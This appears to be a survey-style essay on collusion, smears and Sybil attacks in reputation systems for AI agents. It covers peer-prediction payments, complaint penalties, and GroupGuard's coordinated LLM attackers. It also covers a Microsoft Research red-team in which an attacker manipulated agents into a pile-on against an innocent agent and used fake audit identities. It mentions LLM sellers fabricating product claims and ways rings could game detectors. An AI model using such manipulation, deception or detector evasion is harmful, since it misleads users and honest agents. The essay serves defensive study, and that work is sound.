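In ALIGN's donation game, the recipient does equally well by reporting honestly or falsely, so a very small payment for the truth would make honesty the better choice. But a platform that did not see the donation can only decide which reports deserve the payment by comparing them with other reports.

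### Paying for a good prediction

The simplest scheme pays reporters for agreeing, but it discourages honest criticism of agents with good reputations. A buyer cheated by a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so it would earn more by reporting that all went well. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the peer-prediction method to fix this. The platform uses each buyer's report to update the odds that another buyer will rate the seller well, then pays the first buyer according to how well the updated odds predicted the other buyer's actual report.

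Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, give an example with plumbers. Eighty percent of plumbers are good and do good work 90% of the time, while the rest do good work 15% of the time. A client therefore starts with a 75% chance of good work. After getting good work, it expects another client of the same plumber to get good work with probability 87%, and after getting bad work, with probability 39%. The platform compares its report with one from another client and pays these amounts, in dollars:

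| | Other client reports "good" | Other client reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Client reports "good" | 1.54 | 0 |
| Client reports "bad" | 0 | 2.62 |

If the other client is honest, a client that got good work earns an average of $1.34 (0.87 × 1.54) by reporting "good" and $0.34 (0.13 × 2.62) by reporting "bad". A client that got bad work earns an average of $0.60 by reporting "good" and $1.60 by reporting "bad", so an honest report earns one dollar more in both cases.

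That dollar is also the largest bribe the payments in the table can outweigh. To outweigh a bribe of 100 dollars, the platform would have to multiply every payment by 100, which means paying honest clients about 140 dollars per report. Miller and colleagues show that a platform can balance its budget by charging each reporter for someone else's payment, but reporters may then have to put up money in advance.

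The method works only if a reporter does not know the report the platform will compare with its own. Jurca and Faltings prove that if agents share what they saw before reporting, no payment can make honesty strictly better for everyone. An agent that knows the other reports will give whichever answer pays more given those reports, whether X treated it well or badly. In a public log like ALIGN's, the platform would have to compare each report with a later one. No report follows the last one, so Miller and colleagues suggest keeping the last few reports secret until all of them are in.

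Miller and colleagues also warn that the method may fail if a seller deliberately varies its service, because an honest report then no longer predicts much.

### How a ring collects the payment

Two clients that agree to report "bad" whatever happens will always match, and earn 2.62 each. If they agree on "good", they earn 1.54 each. Honest clients earn only about 1.40 on average, because a plumber's work varies and their reports sometimes differ. Clients that collude on a smear thus earn nearly twice as much as honest ones from payments meant to reward honesty, on top of anything they gain from the smear itself. Jurca and Faltings proved earlier that every scheme of this kind with two possible answers and one comparison report has an equilibrium in which clients lie and earn more than in the honest one.

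Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison report at random after everyone has reported, so that ring members' reports are often compared with honest ones. They were unsure whether a ring that included only some of the reporters could still profit. In the plumber example it can, if it is large enough. A ring that always reports "bad" earns more than honest reporters once it writes more than about 38% of the reports that the platform might choose, while one that always reports "good" needs about 65%. Even a small ring could reach these shares among the few reports about one agent.

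### Payments that resist a ring

Jurca and Faltings make collusion harder by comparing each report with several others. The table shows two of their schemes for four reports about the same plumber. The first is meant to stop all four reporters from agreeing on one strategy, and the second is meant to stop any two from colluding while the other two are honest.

| "Good" reports among the other three | First scheme: pay for "good" | First scheme: pay for "bad" | Second scheme: pay for "good" | Second scheme: pay for "bad" |
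|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 12.37 | 0 | 3.58 |
| 2 | 6.29 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Almost 0 | 0.94 | 0 |

The first scheme pays nothing for unanimity. Honest reporting is the only equilibrium in which all four agents follow the same fixed strategy.

But a ring can give its members different roles. If three members always report "bad" and the fourth always reports "good", each of the three earns 12.37 and the fourth earns almost nothing. Together they earn 37.11, about five times what four honest reporters would earn, and no member can gain by changing only its own report. Jurca and Faltings prove that when all the reporters can coordinate in advance, every payment scheme has a lying equilibrium. They suggest choosing payments that leave at least one member worse off than under honesty, as the fourth member is here. This may stop a ring from forming if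 members cannot share money, but here the other three could easily compensate the fourth.

The second scheme works better because it can rely on two honest reports. Each colluder earns at least a dollar more by telling the truth, whatever its partner reports. The platform pays an honest reporter about 1.25 on average, less than in the original table, because several comparison reports give it more evidence. Jurca and Faltings prove that no scheme can give this guarantee against a ring of more than half the reporters. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, they found that the cost started to rise exponentially once the ring exceeded about a third of the reporters.

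When members of a ring share their earnings, the payments must make honest reporting the most profitable choice for the ring as a whole. Jurca and Faltings found that such payments usually existed if even one reporter outside the ring was honest, although they became very expensive for rings that included more than half of the reporters. The payments ensure only that the ring reports the right number of good and bad experiences. They also work only if the platform knows how often good and bad plumbers do good work, and if the ring would gain less elsewhere by lying than it would lose in payments.

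### A penalty driven by complaints

A community can also deter the misconduct that reports describe. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which 30 language-model sellers write their own listings. The lies are sellers' false claims about their own products, such as calling one waterproof when it is not. The platform cannot check the products and sees only buyers' complaints, some of which are mistaken.

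Let $r$ be a seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, and $D$ the share of its buyers that complain. Each round, the seller's reputation falls by

$$c(1+\lambda r)\max(0, D-\tau)$$

before a small automatic recovery, and a lower reputation means fewer sales. The platform ignores complaints up to the limit $\tau$, and $c$ sets the overall severity. Yang and colleagues set $\tau$ at 7.5%, above the 5% of satisfied buyers that complain by mistake. They set $\lambda$ at about 3.6, so the same excess of complaints costs a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation. This is meant to make up for buyers' tendency to question trusted sellers less.

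This rule gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers among the policies compared, with each of the four models tested (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 89–96% under the other penalties. The rule's tolerance for mistaken complaints is a sensible way to protect honest agents, at least when the mistakes are random.

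The evidence that the penalty deters lying is weaker. The penalty alone barely changed what sellers wrote. They fabricated much less only when a fall in reputation also triggered a note in their prompt saying that something they had changed was hurting their sales and that they should reverse it. When the note stayed in the prompt for later rounds, the share of their added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

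Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers acted out of self-interest rather than obedience. Their control group received a note of similar length at the same times, which rules out the interruption itself as the cause. But only the tested note told sellers to undo something, so the experiment cannot show whether they were reacting to lost sales or obeying that instruction. An owner who profits from a seller's false claims would also have little reason to add the note.

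Yang and colleagues did not test collusion, but they name colluding merchants as a subject for future work. In their simulation, complaints are noisy but never strategic. Judging by the formula, a ring could exploit this quite easily. If ring members made up 3% of an honest seller's buyers and all complained, they would push its complaint rate above 7.5%, and the harsher penalty for trusted sellers would then magnify the smear. A dishonest seller with a complaint rate of 15% could halve it and escape the penalty by arranging one fake satisfied purchase for every real one.

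### Fining false accusers

Fines for rejected reports target smears directly. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes such a fine in a scheme for robots and other physical agents. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. A ring member that reports the ring before the ring does any damage receives the other members' deposits, which gives each member a reason to betray the rest. Because this reward could also tempt agents to accuse innocent ones, a reporter must pay a second deposit, which it loses if the system's manager rejects the report.

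Let $e$ be the chance that the manager believes a false accusation, $r$ the reward and $D$ the fine. The false accuser can expect to gain at most

$$e r - (1-e)D$$

so lying loses money whenever

$$D > \frac{e r}{1-e}$$

With a reward of 10 and a 5% chance of being believed, any fine above 0.53 makes a false report unprofitable. If the chance is 50%, the fine must exceed 10.

Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes false accusations unprofitable. This would be right if the reward were fixed, but in their scheme the reward consists of the accused agents' deposits, and the fine is the same size as one deposit. An agent that falsely accuses $m$ others therefore stands to win $mD$, and its expected gain is

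$$D\left(em - (1-e)\right)$$

The expected profit is positive whenever $e$ is greater than $1/(m+1)$, however large the deposit. An agent that accuses four others profits if the manager believes it more than 20% of the time. A larger deposit increases both the possible gain and the possible loss, so the scheme needs either a separate limit on rewards or a very reliable manager.

Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of ten agents for each setting, including settings with two false accusers. The manager rejected every false report, and the accusers ended with about 6,000 units, compared with 7,000 for honest agents. The difference is the 1,000-unit deposit that each accuser lost. The simulation shows that false accusations lose money when nobody believes them, but not how often a manager would believe a well-prepared one.

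The manager verifies a report by watching whether the accused agents do what it predicted. A ring can stage evidence by provoking that behaviour. In the donation game, for example, a known defector could predict that an honest donor will "defect", and the report would be verified when the donor rightly refuses to help it. Staging could raise $e$ from 5% to 50%, which would increase the necessary fine almost twentyfold for a fixed reward of 10. Liu and colleagues do not analyse this possibility.

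The same test can also punish honest reporters. If a ring learns of a report and calls off its plan, the prediction fails and the whistleblower loses its deposit. Liu and colleagues reply that ring members would have to pay the whistleblower from collateral they had given the ring, but this helps only if the ring demanded collateral.

### How large a fine can be

Heavy fines also silence honest reporters that might be wrong. If the verifier confirms an honest agent's reports with probability $a$, reporting is worthwhile only when

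$$D < \frac{a r}{1-a}$$

If a confirmed report earns a reward of 10 and the chance of confirmation is 90%, an honest agent will risk a fine of up to 90 for a rejected report. If the chance is 60%, it will risk a fine of only 15. Without a reward, any penalty gives it a reason to stay silent, and Backfire imposes an especially heavy one by removing reporters whose reports are rejected.

The false accuser considered so far wants only the official reward. A ring may also profit from the smear itself, so the fine has to outweigh that gain too.

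| Chance that the verifier believes a false report | Smallest deterrent fine, reward of 10 | Smallest deterrent fine, reward of 10 and outside gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 110 |

In the last case, a fine of 110 would deter the ring, but any fine above 90 would silence the honest agent. Raising the reward above 12.5 would again allow a fine that deters the ring but not the honest agent, because honest reports still succeed more often than false ones. As the ring gets better at staging evidence, $e$ approaches $a$ and the reward needed grows without limit.

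False praise is harder to deter with fines because the agent it describes will not ask anyone to check it. If a platform checks one in ten reports of praise and catches every lie it checks, a false report succeeds 90% of the time, so the fine must exceed 90 to outweigh a bribe of 10. If the platform also wrongly rejects one in ten of the honest reports it checks, every honest reporter faces a 1% chance of paying that fine and would need about 0.90 per report to offset the risk.

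## When the liars agree on a story

Fines, payments and reliability scores work only if someone can find out which reports are false. When other reports are the only evidence, a large enough ring with a consistent story can make this impossible.

### Two groups that accuse each other

Suppose a community has eight agents, A to H, and each has reported on all the others. A, B, C and D praise one another and condemn the other four. E, F, G and H praise one another and condemn A, B, C and D. One group is honest and the other is a ring, but the reader has never dealt with any of them.

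Swapping the names of the two groups, so that A becomes E, B becomes F, and so on, leaves exactly the same reports in the log. A rule that uses only the reports and treats agents alike must therefore give A and E the same verdict. Since one of them is honest and the other is a liar, the rule is either wrong about one of them or gives no verdict.

Under majority rule, for example, the community would shun all eight agents, because each has three pieces of praise and four criticisms. A more capable model would do no better with the same log, because the log does not contain enough information to identify the liars.

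*Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2015) gives a general version of this argument. Its model comes from 1960s research on computers whose components test one another. Each agent reports whether certain other agents are honest, and honest agents are always right. If at least half the agents are liars, no method can identify even one honest agent with certainty. When liars are the majority, some of them can imitate the honest group by vouching for one another and reporting everyone else as dishonest, just as the honest agents do.

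The argument assumes that the ring is at least as large as the honest group, that it can tell a mirror-image story, that the reader has only the reports, and that the reader treats all agents alike. The mirror-image story is the easiest condition for a ring to meet. The two attackers in ALIGN already praised each other and smeared everyone else, and were at a disadvantage mainly because there were so few of them. Written reports are harder to mirror than scores because readers may be able to check details, but a language model can easily write as many different accounts as a ring needs.

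### When honest agents are in the majority

A small honest majority can be enough to identify every liar. Suppose 51 out of 100 agents are honest and everyone reports on everyone else. Each honest agent gets praise from at least 50 others, while a liar can get it from at most 48, so counting praise tells them apart.

This fails when agents report on only a few others, as they would in a large market. Suppose 40,000 agents stand in a circle and each reports only on its two neighbours. A ring takes 200 evenly spaced positions, which divide the circle into 200 stretches of 199 agents. It also takes over one stretch, which gives it 399 members, or about 1% of the community. The 200 evenly spaced members condemn both their neighbours. The 199 members in the corrupt stretch praise each other and condemn the ring members at either end, as the honest agents in the other stretches do. All 200 stretches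 look the same, so a reader cannot be certain that any particular agent is honest.

A reader that can't be certain may still usually be right, though. One that trusted a stretch at random would be right 199 times out of 200, but one choosing between two equal groups would be right only half the time.

Alon and colleagues also prove that a slight honest majority can identify almost everyone, even if each agent reports on only a limited number of others, as long as the reports closely connect all parts of the community. A market's log may not meet this condition, because agents choose their own partners and may form clusters with few links between them.

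Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan (2018), in *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't*, studied networks of any shape. For each network, they define a critical number, the smallest number of liars that can hide every honest agent. If there are no more than half that many liars, a fast method can always find at least one honest agent. But if a standard conjecture holds, the liars have no fast method that reliably finds a set of positions close in size to the smallest set that would hide every honest agent.

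Jin and colleagues conclude that it takes more cleverness to be corrupt than to detect corruption. This is a fair summary of the worst cases, but a particular network may have an obvious weak point, such as their example of three powerful institutions that audit only one another. They also note that the ring's best strategies require its members to accuse each other, as in the circle. A detector that looks only for mutual praise could miss such a ring.

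### Evidence from outside the reports

A reader's own dealings can break the tie. Suppose ring members cheat their partners 80% of the time, while honest agents appear to cheat 10% of the time because of mistakes. If E cheats a reader that had no idea which group to believe, the reader should now be 89% sure that E belongs to the ring. Because F, G and H all vouched for E, the same experience is evidence against them too, which makes a ring with a perfectly consistent story fragile.

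A verifier can also break the tie by examining one agent's conduct, and if everyone trusts the verifier, it can break the tie for the whole community. A reader's own experience convinces only that reader, because the ring can answer the reader's accusation with one of its own.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows how a little first-hand evidence can make many unreliable reports useful. In its model, a manager wants to pick the best items from a large collection using ratings from workers, most of whom may be liars. If fewer than half the workers are reliable, the liars can copy the pattern of the honest ratings but apply it to different items, so the manager cannot tell from the ratings alone whom to believe.

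The method looks for large groups of workers who rate alike. If a share $\alpha$ of the workers is reliable, there can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size. The manager rates a few random items and trusts the group whose ratings best match the manager's own. The manager does not have to rate more items as the community grows, but must rate them after everyone else has finished, because a ring that knew which items the manager would check could be honest about those and lie about the rest.

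The method requires many more ratings from each worker than from the manager. Suppose 30% of the workers are reliable, half the items are good, and the manager will accept a loss of 0.1 in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proof requires about 200 ratings from the manager and about 740,000 from each worker. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number for workers can probably be reduced. Their result shows that an honest minority can be enough in principle, but the method is not yet practical.

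A reader can also start with an agent it trusts for reasons outside the log, such as one with the same owner. It can believe that agent's reports, then the reports of agents which that agent vouches for, and so on. This breaks the tie by treating agents unequally. But it relies heavily on the starting point, because a single ring member among the trusted agents could vouch for the rest of the ring.

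### Cooperating without settling the dispute

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes a protocol that works without deciding which group is honest. It gives each pair of users a probability of being allowed to interact, and adjusts that probability as users learn what they gained or lost. Any group whose members follow the protocol earns almost as much as if they had known each other from the start and dealt only with one another. This guarantee holds for every such group at once, so if two groups accuse each other, the members of each could still cooperate among themselves even if the dispute is never settled.

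One of Christiano's examples is close to ALIGN's donation game. A favour costs one user 1 and brings another an average benefit of $1+\varepsilon$. If a share $\alpha$ of the users is honest and there have been $k$ rounds per user, the average honest user earns at least

$$\alpha\varepsilon k - O\left(\frac{\rho k^{2/3}}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the largest possible payoff. The first term is what honest users would earn if they could recognise each other. The second is the cost of learning whom to deal with, and the $O$ means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

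With ALIGN's payoffs and half the users honest, the first term is $2k$ and the second is $10k^{2/3}$ times the unknown constant. If the constant were 1, the guarantee would be positive only after 125 rounds per user, whereas ALIGN's main setup has four. The protocol is therefore better suited to long-lived communities. It also requires honest users to follow it even when they could gain by deviating, and every user to have a verifiable identity.

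### Rings that mostly behave well

Dealing with ring members exposes them only if they cheat often enough. If they cheat 80% of the time and honest agents appear to cheat 10% of the time, a reader needs about two dealings with ring members, on average, to become 95% sure they belong to the ring. If they cheat only 20% of the time, the reader needs about 66.

A ring can also divide the work, so that some members cheat while others behave perfectly and vouch for them. First-hand experience can then lead the reader to trust the wrong group. Suppose the reader expects ring members to cheat 80% of the time but deals with F, a member that always behaves well. After one good dealing, the reader becomes 82% sure that F's group is the honest one. F can also easily make itself look trustworthy by telling the truth about most other agents.

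### Casting suspicion on honest critics

A ring that honest agents outnumber overall may only need to create a tie among the reports about one agent. In the earlier example, where three agents praise X and two criticise it, a reader who saw a 10% chance that the praisers were a ring concluded that X was 92% likely to be bad. Now suppose the reader also suspects that the critics are a ring that always criticises X, and suppose that at most one of the two groups is a ring.

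If the critics are a ring, their reports provide no evidence and only the three praises count. These have a probability of $0.9^3 = 0.729$ if X is good and $0.1^3 = 0.001$ if X is bad. If the reader gives each group a 10% chance of being a ring, the reports have a total probability of

$$0.8 \times 0.00081 + 0.1 \times 0.81 + 0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0817$$

if X is bad, and

$$0.8 \times 0.00729 + 0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.729 = 0.0797$$

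if X is good. The chance that X is bad is then $0.0817/(0.0817+0.0797)$, or about 51%.

| Suspicion that the critics are a ring | Chance that X is bad |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 65% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 20% | 35% |

The ring therefore only has to make the critics look as suspicious as the praisers, rather than show that X is good. If the critics look twice as suspicious, the reader will think X is probably good.

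Honest critics can look coordinated. Several victims of the same agent will all complain about it, perhaps within a short time, and support one another's accounts. A ring could also make honest critics look coordinated on purpose. One of its members could post a complaint about the agent that is true except for one invented detail, hoping that honest critics who read the log will repeat it. A reader that later learns the detail is false may conclude that the critics copied each other. This attack is hypothetical, but it would cause copy detection to discredit honest critics.

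### Honest reporters with the same blind spots

Honest agents can also agree on a false story without any contact, because they run the same or similar language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

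Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern in language models that judge which of two responses is better. They estimate how many independent judges would provide as much evidence as $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Their main group had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time on one set of 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and decision models, another kind of automated judge.

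A recipient in the donation game only has to notice whether it received five units, so shared errors should matter little there. They matter more when agents report on work that is hard to judge, such as code or advice. Suppose X's poor work fools each reporter 10% of the time. If five reporters err independently, it would fool a majority of them about 0.9% of the time. If all five run the same model and always make the same mistakes, it would fool them all 10% of the time. X could improve its odds by testing its work on a copy of that model until it found a flaw that the model missed.

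Honest reporters who make the same errors also look like a ring. In the earlier copying example, three shared false verdicts raised a 1% suspicion to 85%, assuming that honest reporters err independently. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.56, the same three verdicts raise the suspicion to only about 3%. Allowing for this correlation helps a reader avoid accusing honest agents, but it also makes real copiers much harder to catch.

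Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. These examples are again evidence from outside the reports. Mixing different kinds of models may also help, since the errors of frontier judges and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate. On the 400 comparisons, a majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of 11.

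### Coordinated liars in group discussions

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested coordinated attacks in discussions where five agents solved a problem together. Two of the five were attackers that tried to lead the group to a wrong answer in up to three rounds. In *false consensus*, the attackers endorsed each other and claimed that the group had nearly agreed. In *targeted suppression*, they kept attacking one honest agent's credibility. In *group exclusion*, they supported each other and rejected everyone else's suggestions.

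For comparison, the researchers also ran two attacks in which the two malicious agents acted independently. The table shows how often the group chose the wrong answer, averaged over five sets of 100 questions in maths, coding and general knowledge.

| Attack | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: false statements | 31.6% | 32.4% | 47.4% |
| Independent: disruptive personality | 28.0% | 32.8% | 26.8% |
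| Coordinated: false consensus | 46.4% | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| Coordinated: targeted suppression | 42.8% | 50.6% | 47.8% |
| Coordinated: group exclusion | 43.8% | 43.8% | 54.4% |

Tao and colleagues report that coordination raised the success rate by up to 15%, meaning percentage points. That fits DeepSeek-V3.1, where the best coordinated attack beat the best independent one by 14.8 points, but the gap was larger for Qwen3-32B (19.2 points) and smaller for Qwen3-235B (7.0). Coordination clearly helped, but part of the gain may come from both attackers pushing the same wrong answer rather than endorsing each other.

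The GroupGuard defence starts by recording which agents support or question each other. It looks for groups whose members support each other and attack outsiders, and for several agents attacking the same target. But three honest agents that agree on the right answer and dispute the attackers' claims can produce the same pattern. This is an example of the symmetry problem, so the record of support and criticism should not be enough on its own to identify colluders.

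The results are consistent with this. Detection accuracy against false consensus among DeepSeek-V3.1 agents was 63.4% using the record alone. If accuracy means the share of agents classified correctly, calling all five agents honest would score 60%. Accuracy rose to 83.2% when GroupGuard also gave suspicious agents test questions designed to expose attackers. One question asks what the agent would do if a colleague found an error in its code. The answers range from thanking the colleague and fixing the error to asking allies to defend the code together.

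The full GroupGuard system's average accuracy ranged from 71% to 88% across the three attacks and three models. This was at most 2.4 points better than G-Safeguard, an existing detector, although GroupGuard needs no training data. The purpose of the test questions is also fairly obvious, so an attacker could recognise one and choose the cooperative answer. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may learn to disguise themselves.

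The GroupGuard paper also argues that its defense rarely mistakes honest critics for attackers, but about one in five of the agents it flagged when defending against false consensus was honest. With two attackers among five agents, this would mean wrongly flagging about 15% of the honest agents. GroupGuard permanently blocks agents it identifies as malicious from messaging the others, so a colluding ring would benefit from provoking such mistakes.

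These discussions resemble reputation systems because agents have to use public praise and criticism to decide whom to believe. But the discussions last only a few rounds, so there is little history to check. Honest agents in a discussion can also work on the problem themselves and compare their results with what others claim, while a reader of reports about a stranger usually has nothing to compare them with. The attacks may therefore work even better in a reputation system, and the detection rates are weak evidence of how well GroupGuard would do there.

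### A pile-on in a live network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests that are closer to a real reputation system. The tests ran on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in a forum, sent private messages and traded. Agents voted posts up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools.

In one test, an attacker manipulated a trusted agent, Bob, into posting a made-up warning about another agent, Charlie. The attacker then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and add supporting comments. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, with 108 of the comments from Bob. Some agents invented further evidence, such as a claim that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

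Counting reporters instead of reports would give little protection here, because 42 agents took part. A ring normally has to outnumber the honest witnesses, but this attacker got other agents to do its work. Those agents were also responding to the same thread, so their comments were not independent. A system that tracks reliability would penalise Bob and the agents that joined in, but not the attacker, which never posted.

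This is a single striking case, and Microsoft Research does not report how many of the 42 agents the attacker had contacted, how much reputation Charlie lost, or how often such attacks fail.

Another test exploited agents' caution. The attacker used three agents with official-sounding names to contact each target about the same fake audit. The three agents varied their wording and timing, and each told the target that the other two could confirm the story. Many targets checked with those two and then complied. One listed five agents it had messaged privately and summarised the conversations. Another added text from the attacker to its own instructions.

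These agents cross-checked the claim, but they let the party making it choose the witnesses. The second and third confirmations added no evidence because all three came from the same source. Some agents recognised this, and one objected that many voices agreeing does not establish credibility.

Resistance could spread as well. One agent's statement about privacy became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. The platform's agents ran on models ranging from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, but the results are not broken down by model. In an earlier simulated market, Microsoft Research found that hidden instructions easily manipulated smaller models such as GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. Newer models may therefore be harder to recruit for a pile-on, although a model that resists hidden instructions may still believe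 a rumour that many other agents support.

Microsoft Research recommends that agents stop treating a claim as credible just because several others repeat it, and that platforms keep records of which agent told what to whom. Such records could have shown that Bob's warning came from the attacker, which readers could not tell from the public thread. But they would cover only messages sent on the platform, so an attacker that emailed Bob could still stay hidden.

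## One liar with many identities

The three agents that vouched for a fake audit in Microsoft Research's test all worked for one attacker. They were Sybil identities, which one party controls and presents as separate agents. When several of them repeat a lie, readers see each one as a separate witness. A ring has to find members and keep them from betraying one another, but a party with Sybil identities only has to open more accounts.

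Majority rule gives no protection against a party that can create identities at will, even if readers count reporters instead of reports, because that party can create enough reporters to form a majority.

Records of past lies are also less useful against a liar with many identities. A reader that catches one identity lying can doubt everything else under that name, but the next lie will come from a name with no history. Under EscRepVote, for example, every new reporter starts with enough reliability to make the verifier check one report. A liar can use each identity for a single smear and then abandon it, so the escalating penalty never applies. If the verifier wrongly confirms one smear in ten and its errors are independent, 22 throwaway identities have a 90% chance of getting an innocent agent removed.

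A defector that can create new identities at will may not need false praise. If donors in the donation game trust newcomers, an agent that changes its name after every defection collects the same 249 units as one whose recipients all lie for it. A community can prevent this by distrusting newcomers, but that also hurts honest newcomers.

Douceur (2002) showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under assumptions he considered extreme and unrealistic. One is that all parties have roughly equal resources. Otherwise, an attacker with many resources can repeatedly pass any resource test that an honest agent with few resources can pass once.

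### Copying a whole community

A community that cannot prevent fake identities might look for a way of calculating reputations that makes them useless. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric method can do this. Their model is a static graph, a fixed snapshot of what agents have reported about one another. The theorem rules out any method that meets all of these conditions:

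- **Symmetric:** reputations depend only on the pattern of reports, so renaming the agents changes nothing.
- **Sybil-proof:** no agent can improve its position by adding fake identities.
- **Nontrivial:** reports make a difference. (Giving everyone the same score would be immune to fake identities, but useless.)

A liar can create one fake identity for every agent in the community and have the fakes repeat among themselves every report the real agents have made about one another. The log then contains two communities with identical patterns of reports. A symmetric method must give each fake the same reputation as the agent it imitates, so one of the liar's fakes ranks as high as the most trusted honest agent. Two equal groups that accuse each other produce the same kind of tie, but here a single liar can create it alone.

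### Trust from a chosen starting point

The theorem does not rule out methods that treat agents unequally, and Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which methods based on paths or flows through the graph are Sybil-proof. A reader can always use itself as the starting point, because it knows that it is genuine.

Suppose a reader trusts A with 5 units and B with 3, and each of them trusts X with 1. If trust flows along these links like water through pipes, at most 2 units can reach X. X then creates 1,000 fake identities that all trust one another. Any trust that reaches a fake must still pass through the links from A and B to X, so no fake can receive more than the 2 units X could already get.

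If the reader calculates each voter's reputation separately when it counts votes, each of the 1,000 fakes can receive 2 units, and their votes together can be worth 2,000 units. The reader should instead send trust to all the voters at once, so that X and its fakes have to share the same 2 units.

This limits the liar to the trust that honest agents give it, however many names it uses. But the liar can earn more of that trust by behaving well before it lies. An honest agent also receives no trust if nobody near the starting point has dealt with it. Readers with different starting points may disagree about the same agent, so the community no longer shares one score for each agent.

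### EigenTrust with four agents

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) uses a similar idea to give each agent one score across a whole file-sharing network. Each agent $i$ subtracts its bad dealings with agent $j$ from its good ones and counts a negative result as zero. It then divides each result by the total for all agents, so that its trust in the others adds up to 1, and $c_{ij}$ is the share it gives $j$.

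Every agent then repeatedly passes on its own score in these proportions. If $C$ is the table of shares and $t^{(k)}$ is the list of scores after $k$ rounds, the update is

$$t^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{T}t^{(k)} + a\,p$$

The list $p$ divides one unit of trust among pre-trusted agents, such as a network's designers, and $a$ is the share of all trust that goes back to them each round. If $a = 0$, no agent gets special treatment.

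Suppose A and B are honest, while X and Y collude. A gives 90% of its trust to B and 10% to X, which once served it well. B gives 90% to A and 10% to Y. X and Y give all their trust to each other. If all four start with 0.25, then after one round A has $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$ and X has $0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.275$. The table shows what happens next, with $a = 0.2$ in the last two rows.

| | A | B | X | Y |
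|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-trusted agents, after 1 round | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| No pre-trusted agents, after 10 rounds | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.413 | 0.413 |
| No pre-trusted agents, final | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A pre-trusted, final | 0.415 | 0.299 | 0.145 | 0.140 |
| X pre-trusted, final | 0 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.444 |

Without pre-trusted agents, the colluding pair ends up with all the trust, because trust flows in from A and B and never flows out. Making A pre-trusted returns a fifth of all trust to A each round, which limits the pair's share to 29%. The last row shows why Kamvar and colleagues insist that no pre-trusted agent may belong to a colluding group.

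Fake identities cannot raise that 29%. If X and Y added 1,000 of them, A and B would still pass only a tenth of their trust to the group. Without pre-trusted agents, the group would start with 1,002 of the 1,004 equal shares of trust.

But EigenTrust still rewards collusion. If X and Y trusted nobody, the algorithm would pass their trust to A, and the pair would finish with 7%. Praising each other nearly quadruples their total. A single liar can gain in a similar way by inventing an accomplice. If A and B both gave their 10% to X, X could raise its own score from 7% to 16% by creating Y.

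Counting negative results as zero also makes EigenTrust hard to use for smears, since a liar can only withhold trust from its victim. But it also prevents honest agents from warning others about a cheat, because a partner that cheated them gets the same zero as one they have never met.

In simulations with a few pre-trusted peers, Kamvar and colleagues found that EigenTrust greatly reduced fake downloads even when 70% of peers were malicious. But EigenTrust assumes that agents that serve others well also report honestly. Kamvar and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this assumption, in which some malicious peers share only genuine files and use the trust they earn to promote others that share fakes. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found that EigenTrust performs poorly against an attack that combines two kinds of malicious peers. The simulations of independent attackers also assumed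 that the network calculated the scores correctly. In practice, peers would settle disputes about scores by majority vote, and a group that made up more than 40% of the network could corrupt the vote. Kamvar and colleagues thought such a large group unlikely unless one party had created thousands of identities, and suggested charging for entry to prevent that.

### Reviewers on a public registry

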